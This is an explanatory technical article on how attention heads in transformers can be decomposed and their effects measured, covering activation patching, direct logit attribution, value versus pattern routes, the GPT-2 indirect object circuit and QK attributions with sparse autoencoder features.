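# Splitting attention heads into separate contributions and estimating their effects with gradients

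## What does an attention head compute, and how is its effect tested?

Almost all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. Attention heads are the components of a transformer that carry information from one position in a text to another, so explaining how a model used an earlier word requires explaining what its heads did. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer trained networks into understandable parts, study how much a given head contributed to a prediction and which earlier words or components that contribution came from. They measure the contribution by changing the head's output and observing how the prediction changes. They trace its origin by writing the output as a sum of parts. Both take a lot of computation in large models, so a growing number of methods estimate the results from gradients, the derivatives also used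 in training.

The standard test case is a prompt such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", which a competent model continues with "Alice". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) named this task indirect object identification and worked out which heads perform it in GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019.

### From tokens to logits

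A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It looks up a vector for each token, called the embedding, and GPT-2 adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The model then keeps one vector per token and repeatedly adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. All later components can read what a component adds, unless one of them subtracts it.

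The additions come in layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel, and a feed-forward network (MLP), which processes every token's vector separately. Write $x_i^{l}$ for the residual stream at token $i$ as it enters layer $l$, $o_i^{l,h}$ for the output of head $h$, and $f_i^{l}$ for the output of the MLP. Then

$$x_i^{l+1} = x_i^{l} + \sum_h o_i^{l,h} + f_i^{l}.$$

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, 144 in total, and its vectors have 768 numbers. Heads are usually labeled by layer and number, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

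After the last layer, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the vector at the final token into logits, one score $z_t$ for every token $t$ in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$P(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}.$$

Before each head, each MLP and the unembedding, the model normalises the vector by shifting and rescaling its numbers to a standard spread. A hat, as in $\hat{x}_i$, marks the normalised vector. Most decompositions treat the scale factor as a constant, which makes this otherwise nonlinear operation linear.

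### The equations of one head

A head computes three vectors from the residual stream, using three learned matrices. (The layer and head indices are left off here, as are constant bias terms.)

$$q_i = W_Q\hat{x}_i, \qquad k_j = W_K\hat{x}_j, \qquad v_j = W_V\hat{x}_j$$

The query $q_i$ belongs to the destination token $i$, where the head writes. The key $k_j$ and the value $v_j$ belong to a source token $j$, from which it reads. Query and key together give the attention score, and a softmax over all source tokens up to and including $i$ converts the scores into attention weights, which add up to one:

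$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i^{\top}k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{r\le i} e^{s_{ir}}}$$

The attention weights depend only on the differences between scores. If the score at "Alice" exceeds the score at "Bob" by 2, "Alice" gets $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the weight. The division by $\sqrt{d_h}$, where $d_h$ is the length of the key (64 in GPT-2 small), comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer. The dot product of two random vectors tends to grow in size with their length, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores would make the softmax's gradient almost vanish. This effect, known as saturation, also makes gradient estimates of a head's effect less reliable.

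Finally the head mixes the values according to the weights, and an output matrix $W_O$ maps the mixture back into the residual stream:

$$o_i = W_O\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}v_j$$

Vaswani and colleagues wrote this last step differently, stacking the results of all heads and multiplying them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that the two forms are equivalent, so one can treat heads as independent units whose outputs add.

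They also observed that where a head attends and what it moves are separable. The queries and keys determine the attention weights, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head moves from a token it attends to. A change earlier in the model can therefore reach the head's output through the vectors $v_j$ (the value route), through the weights $a_{ij}$ (the pattern route), or, often, through both at once.

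Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share their keys and values. With $H$ heads and $n_{kv}$ sets of key and value matrices, head $h$ uses set $\lfloor h/r\rfloor$, where $r = H/n_{kv}$. Qwen2.5-7B, which *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) studies, has 28 heads and 4 such sets, so seven heads share each key and value. The equations above still hold for each head, but replacing a single value vector in Qwen2.5-7B changes the outputs of seven heads.

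### A single number for the decision

A run of GPT-2 ends in some 50,000 logits. Before anyone can say how much a head mattered, they have to reduce these to one number, the metric. For a choice between two answers the usual metric is the logit difference:

$$m = z_{\text{Alice}} - z_{\text{Bob}} = \log\frac{P(\text{Alice})}{P(\text{Bob})}$$

The second equality holds because both probabilities have the same denominator. Anything that raises the logits of both names equally cancels out, such as the effect of a component that only predicts that a name comes next, not which one. The metric is also linear in the logits. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that the logits are a sum of one term for each head, one for each MLP and one for the embedding, so each component adds its own share to $m$ (again with the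 final scale factor held constant).

Probability lacks this property, and it can miss some heads' effects. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared metrics on the indirect object task. When they swapped names to create the altered prompts, the logit difference detected both heads known to push against the right answer, while probability detected only one. They recommend the logit difference.

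The logit difference ignores every answer except the two names. Over 100,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues found a mean logit difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The right name had a higher logit than the wrong one on 99.3% of the prompts, but its average probability was only 49%. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, let the same model write out its answer and counted only the correct name as a success. The model succeeded on 79.7% of their 300 prompts, which differed from those Wang and colleagues used. It failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which the object was "the keys", and on 19 of the other 255. A head's importance for the task is therefore specific to the metric and the set of prompts used to measure it.

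### Activation patching

A head can attend to the right word and still have no influence on the answer. Activation patching tests for influence directly. It needs a clean prompt, here the sentence about Alice and Bob, and a matching counterfactual prompt with a different answer. The counterfactual here is "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Bob". Because the two prompts differ in a single token, the model computes much the same things about English, shops and drinks in both, and the experiment isolates what depends on the repeated name.

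The experimenter first runs the model on the counterfactual prompt and stores its activations, then runs it on the clean prompt and records $m$. In a third run, again on the clean prompt, the experimenter overwrites one activation with the stored one and lets the model recompute everything that comes after. If $n$ is the node under test, say the output of head 9.9 at the last token, and $n^{\text{cf}}$ is its stored value, the effect is

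$$I(n) = m(\text{clean} \mid n \leftarrow n^{\text{cf}}) - m(\text{clean}).$$

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, use this definition, average it over many prompt pairs and take the absolute value as the node's contribution. For example, suppose $m$ is 3.5 on the clean prompt and −3.5 on the counterfactual one, and patching the clean run lowers $m$ to 2.1. Then $I(n) = -1.4$, a drop of a fifth of the difference in $m$ between the two prompts. Zhang and Nanda patch in the opposite direction, from the clean run into the counterfactual one, and divide the change in $m$ by that difference. A score of 0 means the patch restored nothing, and 1 means it restored the clean result. The two directions can give different results, and researchers also use other replacements, such as zeros or averages.

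Because the later layers recompute their outputs, $I(n)$ is a total effect, which includes the effects of any resulting changes in later heads and MLPs. The direct effect is the part that reaches the output without passing through those heads and MLPs.

The two initial runs are needed only once, but testing each node requires another forward pass, a full computation from prompt to logits.

### The published circuit in GPT-2 small

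Wang and colleagues labeled four positions to describe the heads. In the running example, IO is "Alice", S1 and S2 are the first and second "Bob", and END is the final "to", where the model must produce its answer. They worked backwards from the logits with path patching. This variant replaces a head's output only along its direct route into a chosen later component, while the other heads keep their clean values.

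The name mover heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, are nearest the output. At END they attend to IO with an average weight of 0.59 and copy that name. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues passed the vectors of name tokens straight through each head's value and output matrices. The input name was among the top five logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

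The name movers copy "Alice" rather than "Bob" because of four S-inhibition heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. These heads also write at END, but they attend mostly to S2. Their output enters the name movers' queries and lowers the attention to the subject. It carries two signals, the subject's name and the position of its first occurrence, which Wang and colleagues separated by patching in outputs from sentences with altered names or swapped positions. The position signal had the larger effect. Inverting it lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, compared with 1.77 for inverting the name signal and −3.16 for inverting both.

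Heads in earlier layers provide that position. The duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 3.0 act at S2, attend back to S1 and signal that the name has occurred before. A pair of induction heads, which normally continue repeated text, provides the same information with the help of heads that attend to the previous token. The circuit also contains two negative name movers, which lower the logit of the name they attend to, and eight backup name movers, which take over when the regular name movers are missing.

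The circuit has 26 heads, each at particular token positions, which together make up 1.1% of all head-token pairs. When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every other head with an average, the model kept 87% of its logit difference. They acknowledged that they had left the MLPs untouched and could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to S2. They also found that removing some sets of heads from both the circuit and the model made the two differ by as much as 3.09.

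Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) later checked, in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, whether the circuit gives the same answer as the full model on each prompt. On 26,000 fresh prompts, it agreed in 99.3% of the cases where the model was right but reproduced only 14% of the model's 225 errors. Restoring 63 further combinations of head and position raised that figure to 75% and lowered agreement on the prompts the model got right by 0.4 percentage points. In most of the recovered errors, the name movers already in the circuit copied the wrong name because the S-inhibition heads now received extra information, some of it about the object being given. The published roles describe how the model succeeds but omit much of the other information these heads receive.

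More recently, *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) uses the task on the newer models LLaMA-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5, as well as three sizes of GPT-2. Venkatesh found that taking out one head removed about 90% or more of the logit difference in each of three Qwen2.5 models, whose heads share keys and values. Models from the older Pythia family, whose heads do not share them, lost 80% only after two to five heads were taken out. The families also differ in their training data, so sharing may not be the cause.

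### Mixed sources and multiplying tests

The patch replaces head 9.9's entire output at once, so it can show that the head matters but not which information it used. If each word and the full stop count as one token, the running example has 13 tokens, and the head's output at END is a weighted sum of 13 value vectors. Each value vector is computed from a residual stream, which is the sum of the embedding, the outputs of the 108 heads in layers 0 to 8, and nine MLP outputs. That makes 118 terms per token and 1,534 in all, any of which may also have shaped the attention weights.

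Exact tests of smaller pieces are easy to define but take a lot of compute. Patching each head at each token of this one short prompt takes 144 × 13 = 1,872 forward passes, and averaging over 500 prompt pairs takes 936,000. Testing queries, keys and values separately would triple that. Zhang and colleagues had 3,574 candidate additions to a circuit in this same small model, and screened them with gradients before running exact interventions. At the level of single neurons in a large model, Kramár and colleagues put the number of nodes at 2.7 billion for one prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla 70B, a model from Google DeepMind. Attribution patching, the gradient estimate they set out to improve, covers all the nodes for a prompt pair with two forward passes and one backward pass, but it only approximates their effects.

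## How can one head's output be split into separate parts?

Head 9.9's output splits exactly into its 1,534 terms if the attention weights stay fixed as the model computed them. The same arithmetic gives each term's direct contribution to the choice between "Alice" and "Bob", but it doesn't explain why the head attended where it did. Comparing two prompts is harder because the weights and the values can both change, and part of the combined effect can't be attributed to either change alone.

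### A sum over source tokens

The head's last step multiplies a weighted sum of value vectors by $W_O$. Multiplying the sum gives the same result as multiplying each vector and then adding, so the output can be written as

$$o_i = \sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,W_{OV}\,\hat{x}_j, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V.$$

Each source token $j$ now has its own vector in the sum. Elhage and colleagues call $W_{OV}$ the output-value or OV matrix. In GPT-2 small it is a 768 × 768 matrix, but everything it transmits passes through a value vector of 64 numbers. The head can therefore pick up at most 64 independent directions from the residual stream at a source token. The model never forms this matrix, since multiplying by two thin matrices takes much less computation.

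A source token's contribution depends on both the attention weight and the value vector it multiplies. Elhage and colleagues noticed that heads sometimes attend to a default token when nothing in the text matches what they respond to. That token's value vector tends to be small, so the token contributes little even when its weight is large. The researchers therefore plotted each weight multiplied by the length of the value vector. Others, surveyed by Ferrando and colleagues, measure the length after applying the output matrix.

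The vector at each source token is itself a sum of everything that earlier components wrote there. Let $\hat{c}_j$ be the normalised contribution of component $c$ at token $j$, where $c$ runs over the embedding and all earlier heads and MLPs. Then

$$o_i = \sum_{j\le i}\sum_c a_{ij}\,W_{OV}\,\hat{c}_j.$$

For head 9.9 at the final "to", one of these terms is what duplicate-token head 0.1 wrote at the second "Bob". (Constant biases add one further vector. The attention weights always add up to one, so that vector is the same wherever the head attends.)

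This second split works only with a frozen normalisation scale. The model normalises $x_j$ by subtracting the mean of its entries and dividing by their standard deviation $\sigma$. Subtracting the mean is linear, but $\sigma$ depends on all the components together. Suppose two components contribute (1, −1) and (2, −2). Their sum, (3, −3), has standard deviation 3 and normalises to (1, −1). Normalising each component separately would give (1, −1) twice, which adds up to (2, −2). Dividing both by the shared 3 gives (1/3, −1/3) and (2/3, −2/3), which add up to (1, −1).

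Freezing the scale makes the sum exact for the run the scale came from, but the terms do not show what would happen if a component were removed. In the example, the first component gets a third of the credit, yet without it the model would divide (2, −2) by 2 and still get (1, −1). The discrepancy is smaller when the component is a small part of the total.

Normalisation could also make the parts depend on one another, since a token's embedding affects the scale applied to its position vector. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) tests this in the first attention layer of a transformer trained on walks across a grid, where the residual stream holds only a token part and a position part. A sum of one vector per token and one per position reproduced the head's output almost perfectly, and the interaction between the two accounted for less than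 0.002% of the variance. This is a favourable case because the model is small and there are only two parts, so it provides little evidence about layer 9 of GPT-2.

### Where a head attends and what it moves

The attention scores can be rewritten in the same way. Only the product of the query and key matrices matters:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{\hat{x}_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,\hat{x}_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top}W_K.$$

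The QK matrix $W_{QK}$ thus determines where the head attends, and the OV matrix determines what it moves. To study what the head moves separately from where it attends, Elhage and colleagues suggest running the model twice. The first run records the attention weights, and the second uses them in place of the weights it would have computed from its queries and keys. With the attention weights fixed, the logits of a model without MLPs are a linear function of the input tokens, ignoring normalisation.

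*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) applies this framework to the running task in attention-only transformers. In these models, the residual stream contains only embeddings and head outputs, so the split can continue back to the input. In GPT-2, the split stops at each MLP, and the MLP's output counts as one term because it is not a linear function of the MLP's input.

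Multiplying by the embedding matrix $W_E$ and the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns $W_{OV}$ and $W_{QK}$ into tables with one row and one column per vocabulary token. Each entry of $W_U W_{OV} W_E$ is how much attending to one token changes another token's logit. Each entry of $W_E^{\top}W_{QK}W_E$ is how much a pair of tokens changes the attention score. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries.

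Elhage and colleagues used such tables to examine a model with a single attention layer. They judged that 10 of its 12 heads mostly copied, meaning that attending to a token raised the logit of that token or similar ones. They based this on the OV tables' mainly positive eigenvalues, which indicate groups of tokens that raise their own logits. But they cautioned that a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logits of some tokens it is supposed to copy.

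The separation also limits what one head can express. Suppose a head attends from both "in" and "at" back to "keep", and reading "keep" raises the logits of "mind" and "bay". This helps with "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", but it also makes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely, because the destination token affects only how strongly the head reads "keep", not what information it moves. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in their one-layer models.

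### How one head feeds another

The output of an earlier head can enter a later one through any of its three input matrices, and the published circuit for indirect objects has examples of each:

- **Query composition:** the name movers' queries read what the S-inhibition heads wrote at the final "to".
- **Key composition:** a previous-token head writes information about each token's predecessor, and an induction head's keys read it. The induction head can then find the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word.
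- **Value composition:** the S-inhibition heads carry to the end what the duplicate-token heads wrote at the second "Bob".

With frozen attention weights, value composition reduces to multiplication. Two heads in sequence act as a single head, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. Its attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns, and its OV matrix is the product of their OV matrices. If the first head gives S1 a weight of 0.9 when writing at S2, and the second gives S2 a weight of 0.8 when writing at the end, the pair moves information from S1 through S2 to the end with a weight of 0.72. The number of such pairs grows with the square of the number of layers. Query and key composition do not reduce to a product like this, because their effects pass through the softmax.

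The weights alone give a rough measure of how well two heads fit together. For value composition, Elhage and colleagues compute

$$\frac{\lVert W_{OV}^{h_2}W_{OV}^{h_1}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{OV}^{h_2}\rVert_F\,\lVert W_{OV}^{h_1}\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. A large value means that the later head reads many of the directions in which the earlier one writes. Replacing $W_{OV}^{h_2}$ with $W_{QK}^{h_2}$ gives the measure for keys, and its transpose gives the one for queries. From each result they subtract what random matrices of the same shape would produce.

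In a two-layer model, this measure showed important composition from one previous-token head into the keys of the induction heads. Two induction heads also relied on a head that attended to the last several tokens. The first calculation, distorted by a software bug, had seemed to show that only the link from the previous-token head was significant. The measure uses no text, so it can show that two heads are able to pass information, but not that they do so on a particular prompt.

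### Direct logit attribution

To find out how much a part of the output favours "Alice" over "Bob", one compares it with the direction in the residual stream that separates the two names. Let $u$ be the row of $W_U$ for "Alice" minus the row for "Bob", adjusted for the fixed parts of the final normalisation, and let $\sigma$ be the final scale. A head's direct contribution to the logit difference is then $u^{\top}o_i/\sigma$, and the share from source token $j$ is

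$$a_{ij}\,y_j, \qquad y_j = \frac{u^{\top}W_{OV}\,\hat{x}_j}{\sigma}.$$

The projected value $y_j$ is what the head would add to the logit difference if it gave all its attention to token $j$. Ferrando and colleagues call this kind of measurement direct logit attribution. A positive result means the part favours "Alice". As with the normalisation before the head, the contributions add up only if they all share one frozen scale.

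The calculation for logits also works when $u$ is the direction that activates a particular unit in a later layer, instead of a direction from the unembedding. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, multiply this direction by the transpose of $W_{OV}$ to get the corresponding direction at the source token. The dot product of that direction with the token's residual stream, times the attention weight, is the token's contribution to the unit through that head.

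Direct contributions can vary a lot between similar prompts. In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2023) studied how the language model Pythia-2.8b answers questions about short stories. They measured direct effects with path patching into the logits, taking the replacements from a prompt with a different question. They then listed the components responsible for more than 3% of the total effect on each prompt, and these lists overlapped by only 18% on average. One head contributed directly to naming the city when it was Cusco but not for most other cities, so an average over many prompts could miss that head entirely.

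Their measurement also differs from the dot product above. Direct logit attribution compares a head with one that writes nothing, so a head that always adds 1 to the logit difference gets the same credit on every prompt, even if it ignores the names. Comparing two prompts cancels this constant part and leaves only the change in the head's contribution.

### Two routes and an interaction

Suppose the attention weights change from $a_j$ on the clean prompt to $a_j'$ on the counterfactual one, and the projected values from $y_j$ to $y_j'$. Write $\Delta$ for the counterfactual number minus the clean one, and use the same final scale for both runs. The change in the head's direct contribution is then exactly

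$$\sum_j a_j'y_j' - \sum_j a_jy_j = \underbrace{\sum_j a_j\,\Delta y_j}_{\text{value route}} + \underbrace{\sum_j \Delta a_j\,y_j}_{\text{pattern route}} + \underbrace{\sum_j \Delta a_j\,\Delta y_j}_{\text{interaction}}.$$

The value route is the effect of changing the values while keeping the old attention weights, and the pattern route is the effect of changing the attention weights while keeping the old values. The interaction arises only at tokens where both the value and the weight changed.

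Take a head with two source tokens. Its weights go from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.3, 0.7), and its projected values from (2, −1) to (0.5, 1). The value route contributes 0.8 × (−1.5) + 0.2 × 2 = −0.8. The pattern route contributes −0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = −1.5. The interaction is (−0.5) × (−1.5) + 0.5 × 2 = +1.75, which is larger than either route. Together they give −0.55. The four possible combinations of weights and values show where this comes from:

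| | Clean values | Counterfactual values |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Clean weights** | 1.40 | 0.60 |
| **Counterfactual weights** | −0.10 | 0.85 |

Changing the weights alone moves attention to a token that favours the wrong answer. But in the counterfactual run that token favours the right answer, so making both changes together does much less damage than either change alone would suggest.

How much of the total to blame on each route depends on what happens to the interaction:

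| Interaction goes to | Value route | Pattern route |
|---|---:|---:|
| Neither (+1.75 kept separate) | −0.80 | −1.50 |
| Value route | +0.95 | −1.50 |
| Pattern route | −0.80 | +0.25 |
| Both equally | +0.075 | −0.625 |

The effect through each route can be positive or negative. The two middle rows correspond to making the changes one after the other. If the weights change first, then changing the values has an effect of +0.95, because the new weights apply to them. If the values change first, then changing the weights has an effect of +0.25.

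The equal split is the average of these two orders, which game theorists call the Shapley value. It multiplies each change by the average of the other quantity over the two runs, so swapping the clean and counterfactual prompts only reverses the signs. Without the equal split, the direction of the experiment matters. Replacing the values in the clean run lowers the contribution by 0.8, but putting the clean values back into the counterfactual run also lowers it, by 0.95. Still, the equal split is a convention for sharing credit, and a reader who sees only +0.075 for the value route would not learn that changing the values alone had an effect of −0.8.

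The pattern route is also hard to divide among individual tokens. The changes in attention weights add up to zero, so subtracting the same constant from all the projected values changes each token's share but not the route's total. In the example, the shares are −1.0 and −0.5, but they become −0.3 and −1.2 if the values are measured relative to the head's clean output of 1.4. Both pairs add up to −1.5.

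The choice of counterfactual prompt can remove some of these ambiguities. In the running example, the clean and counterfactual prompts first differ at the ninth token, where "Bob" becomes "Alice". In GPT-2, later tokens can't affect activations at earlier ones, so the activations at the first eight tokens are identical in both runs. Any change in what a name mover takes from the original "Alice" and "Bob" must therefore come entirely through the pattern route. Value changes and interactions can arise only at the last five tokens. A counterfactual with different names in the first sentence would change the values at those names too.

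### Moving the pattern without the values

The split describes arithmetic inside one head. Finding out whether the two routes affect the final answer differently requires an experiment, and a good one uses inputs for which the two routes predict different answers.

Variengien and Winsor had already used a related design for whole layers. They took two prompts, each with a story and a question, and copied the residual stream at the last token from the first prompt's run into the second's. When they did this in the middle layers, the model often answered the first prompt's question about the second prompt's story. That answer, which was correct for neither original prompt, kept at least 70% of its normal probability in 98 of 106 combinations of model and task. The patch changed later heads' queries and left the story's keys and values alone, but it replaced everything at the last token, so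 it could not isolate the effect of the attention weights.

In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) made that separation in looped transformers, which pass their activations through the same layers several times. Their small models follow arrows from node to node in a graph. Inserting a learned linear layer before one extra loop makes the model advance its answer by one arrow.

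In the first run of the experiment, the model is at node C, and an arrow leads from C to D. In the second run, it is at node A, and the graph has arrows from A to B and from C to E. Without patching, the model answers D in the first run and B in the second. A pattern patch replaces a head's attention weights in the second run with those from the first, but keeps the second run's values. If the weights carry the location and the values carry the content, the head should look up C in the second graph and produce E. An output patch copies the weights and values together from the first run, so it should transfer D.

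The predictions mostly held. When Wu and colleagues patched one selected head in the graph models, pattern patches produced E in 77.8% of cases and output patches produced D in 80.9%. They repeated the test with sixteen heads of Ouro-2.6B, a looped language model they had lightly fine-tuned to track who holds a letter after a series of transfers. There the figures were 71.1% and 93.8%.

A patch that only disrupted the model would make it answer B less often but would not specifically favour E, so this result is stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy. The percentages come from favourable cases, though. Wu and colleagues selected the heads in advance, on separate data, and chose three graph models whose intermediate answers advanced at different speeds. In the graph test, they also kept only cases where the model had correctly represented the current and next node before the patch.

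Another experiment measured how much of the linear layer's effect passes through the attention weights. On requests for eight transfers, Ouro answered none of 256 prompts correctly without the layer and 251 with it. Copying only the attention weights from the run with the layer into the run without it gave 248 correct answers, while copying only the values gave none, so the weights were nearly sufficient in this model. They accounted for less of the effect in the graph models, where copying them raised accuracy from 39.2% to 61.6%, compared with 99.7% for the layer itself.

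### Heads that never write the answer

Direct logit attribution would miss heads that act mainly by changing what later heads do, such as the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues found in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) that such heads are common in models that process both images and text.

Lietzow and colleagues showed five models pictures of familiar objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry, and asked either what colour the object was in the picture or what colour it usually is. They patched each head's output at the last token from the run on one question into the run on the other, and found that 2.5% to 4.8% of heads strongly influenced the answer. Most of these heads promoted the answer that fit the run their output came from. When they set the outputs of all the promoting heads to zero, 68% to 96% of the answers about the usual colour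 flipped to the colour in the picture, but only 0.8% to 7.5% of the answers about the picture changed.

They then took the difference between each influential head's outputs under the two questions, converted it into logits, and checked whether the competing colours appeared among the 20 tokens with the highest or lowest logits. A few late heads put the colour from the picture among the top 20 in more than 80% of the examples. Most of the others almost never had either colour among the highest or lowest 20, despite their strong causal effects. The cutoff of 20 tokens could miss a head that pushes weakly towards a colour, but it is unlikely to explain why so many influential heads scored near zero.

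The models differed in how these heads worked. In Qwen-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, the share of attention on the image was 0.19 to 0.24 higher on average when the question concerned the picture, which suggests the pattern route. In PaliGemma the share hardly changed, and Lietzow and colleagues concluded that the information its heads read from the attended tokens changed instead, which would be the value route. However, they summed attention over all image tokens, so they would have missed a shift from one part of the picture to another. Their patches also replaced whole head outputs, changing weights and values together. A pattern patch like the one in the looped transformers would show which route PaliGemma's heads use.

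## Why did the head attend to that token?

A name mover head in GPT-2 attends from the final "to" back to "Alice" because the attention score at "Alice" is higher than the scores at the other tokens. Splitting the head's output treats the resulting attention weights as fixed. The score can also be split exactly, into one term for each pair of a part at the destination token and a part at the source token, but the attention weight can't, because it also depends on the scores of all the other tokens.

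The methods that use this split differ mainly in how they choose the parts. Some use features learned from the model's activations, others use directions calculated from the head's weights, and one starts from features the researcher defines in advance.

### An exact sum for the score

The score is bilinear, which means that it is linear in the destination token's vector when the source token's vector is fixed, and the other way round. If the two vectors are sums of parts $\hat{b}_i$ and $\hat{c}_j$, with the normalisation scales frozen, multiplying out gives

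$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}}\sum_b\sum_c \hat{b}_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,\hat{c}_j,$$

plus a few terms for constant biases. With the 118 components that feed head 9.9 as parts, each source token's score is a sum of 118 × 118 = 13,924 pair terms.

Suppose only four terms matter for the score at "Alice", with values 3.0, −0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and that there is a single rival token with a score of 0.8. The terms add up to 2.8, so "Alice" gets a weight of $1/(1+e^{0.8-2.8})$, or 0.88. Removing terms has these effects:

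| Removed | Score at "Alice" | Weight on "Alice" |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 2.8 | 0.88 |
| 3.0 | −0.2 | 0.27 |
| −0.5 | 3.3 | 0.92 |
| 0.2 | 2.6 | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.87 |
| All four | 0.0 | 0.31 |

Removing the terms one at a time lowers the weight by a total of 0.60, but removing all four together lowers it by 0.57. A term's importance also depends on the rival token's score. If that score were −4 instead of 0.8, "Alice" would keep a weight of 0.98 even without the largest term. A term that raises both scores equally has no effect on the weight. For example, a term that raises the scores of all names equally helps explain why a head attends to "Alice" rather than "store", but not why it attends to "Alice" more than "Bob".

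### Learned features

Whole components are awkward units of analysis because one head's output can carry several kinds of information. Many researchers therefore use sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to reconstruct an activation as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Each dictionary vector is called a feature, and researchers label it by looking at the texts in which it is active.

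Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, applied this to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced the vector at each of the two tokens with the sum of its active features, a constant bias and an error term for what the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. They called the resulting pair terms QK attributions. These terms add up to the score only if those involving the errors are included.

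Each term for a pair of features is the product of their activations and a number that depends only on the head's weights. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) collects these numbers in a table for each head. The table shows how strongly the head would match any two features, and the activations determine which matches occur in a given prompt.

One of Kamath and colleagues' prompts was "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". In the heads that carried the name forward, the largest terms matched the second "Aunt" with features for names in general and for the names of aunts and uncles. To test this, the researchers reduced the aunt-or-uncle feature at "Sally" only where the selected heads computed their scores. The model then predicted generic names for aunts instead of "Sally". This required changing roughly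 3% to 10% of the model's heads. When the researchers froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many, which suggests that other heads otherwise compensate.

An attention score can also contain several independent matches. When the aunt was called "Mary Sue" and the prompt ended in "Aunt Mary", one match was between "Mary" and a feature for the token after "Mary", and another was between aunt-or-uncle features on the query and key sides. The cross terms between the two matches were weak.

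The method also revealed an unexpected mechanism when the researchers asked the model whether the colour of a banana is yellow. One set of heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together, and another set attended when they didn't. The researchers had expected the model to recall the banana's colour and compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. The term for yellow and banana was positive in the first set of heads and negative in the second, and the term for red and banana had the opposite signs. Adding a "red" feature and reducing a "yellow" one in these heads' queries shifted their attention as predicted and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seemed to distinguish correct sums, such as 18 + 5 = 23, from incorrect ones.

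Error terms can hide part of an explanation. On a multiple-choice question, Kamath and colleagues traced the model's attention to a "correct answer" feature at the correct option, but error terms obscured how the model had computed that feature. Another difficulty is that the number of terms grows with the square of the number of active features. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) points out that attention sometimes depends on a balance of positive and negative terms, so listing the largest ones may not produce a simple rule. Its analysis assumes that the head moves the content of the same features that attract attention, which is not always true.

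### From one prompt to a general rule

A list of terms explains one attention score and can suggest the wrong rule for other inputs. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes an interactive tool that computes QK attributions for any pair of tokens and shows how a head behaves across many texts. One head examined in the paper connects the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776". The attributions matched a feature for "1" with one for the three-digit ending, which suggested that the head would respond to all years from 1000 to 1999. But when the researchers tried each year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986.

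For another head, examples from ordinary text suggested some relation between places and people, but it was unclear which. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one of them was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others. This happened because, after subtracting averages, a country's query had a mean cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and +0.01 with those of other cities. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and −1 for opposite ones.) In the residual stream, a country and its own cities had a similarity of +0.17, so the head's matrices reversed the sign.

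QK attributions then helped explain an example that had looked like noise. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the same head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a". The largest term paired an Ivory Coast feature with a Zambia feature, which an earlier head had written at "a" after reading the name of a Zambian nonprofit. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" lowered the attention weight from 0.87 to 0.08. With the other 51 African countries in its place, the median weight was 0.27, so a mismatch between countries explains only part of the original 0.87.

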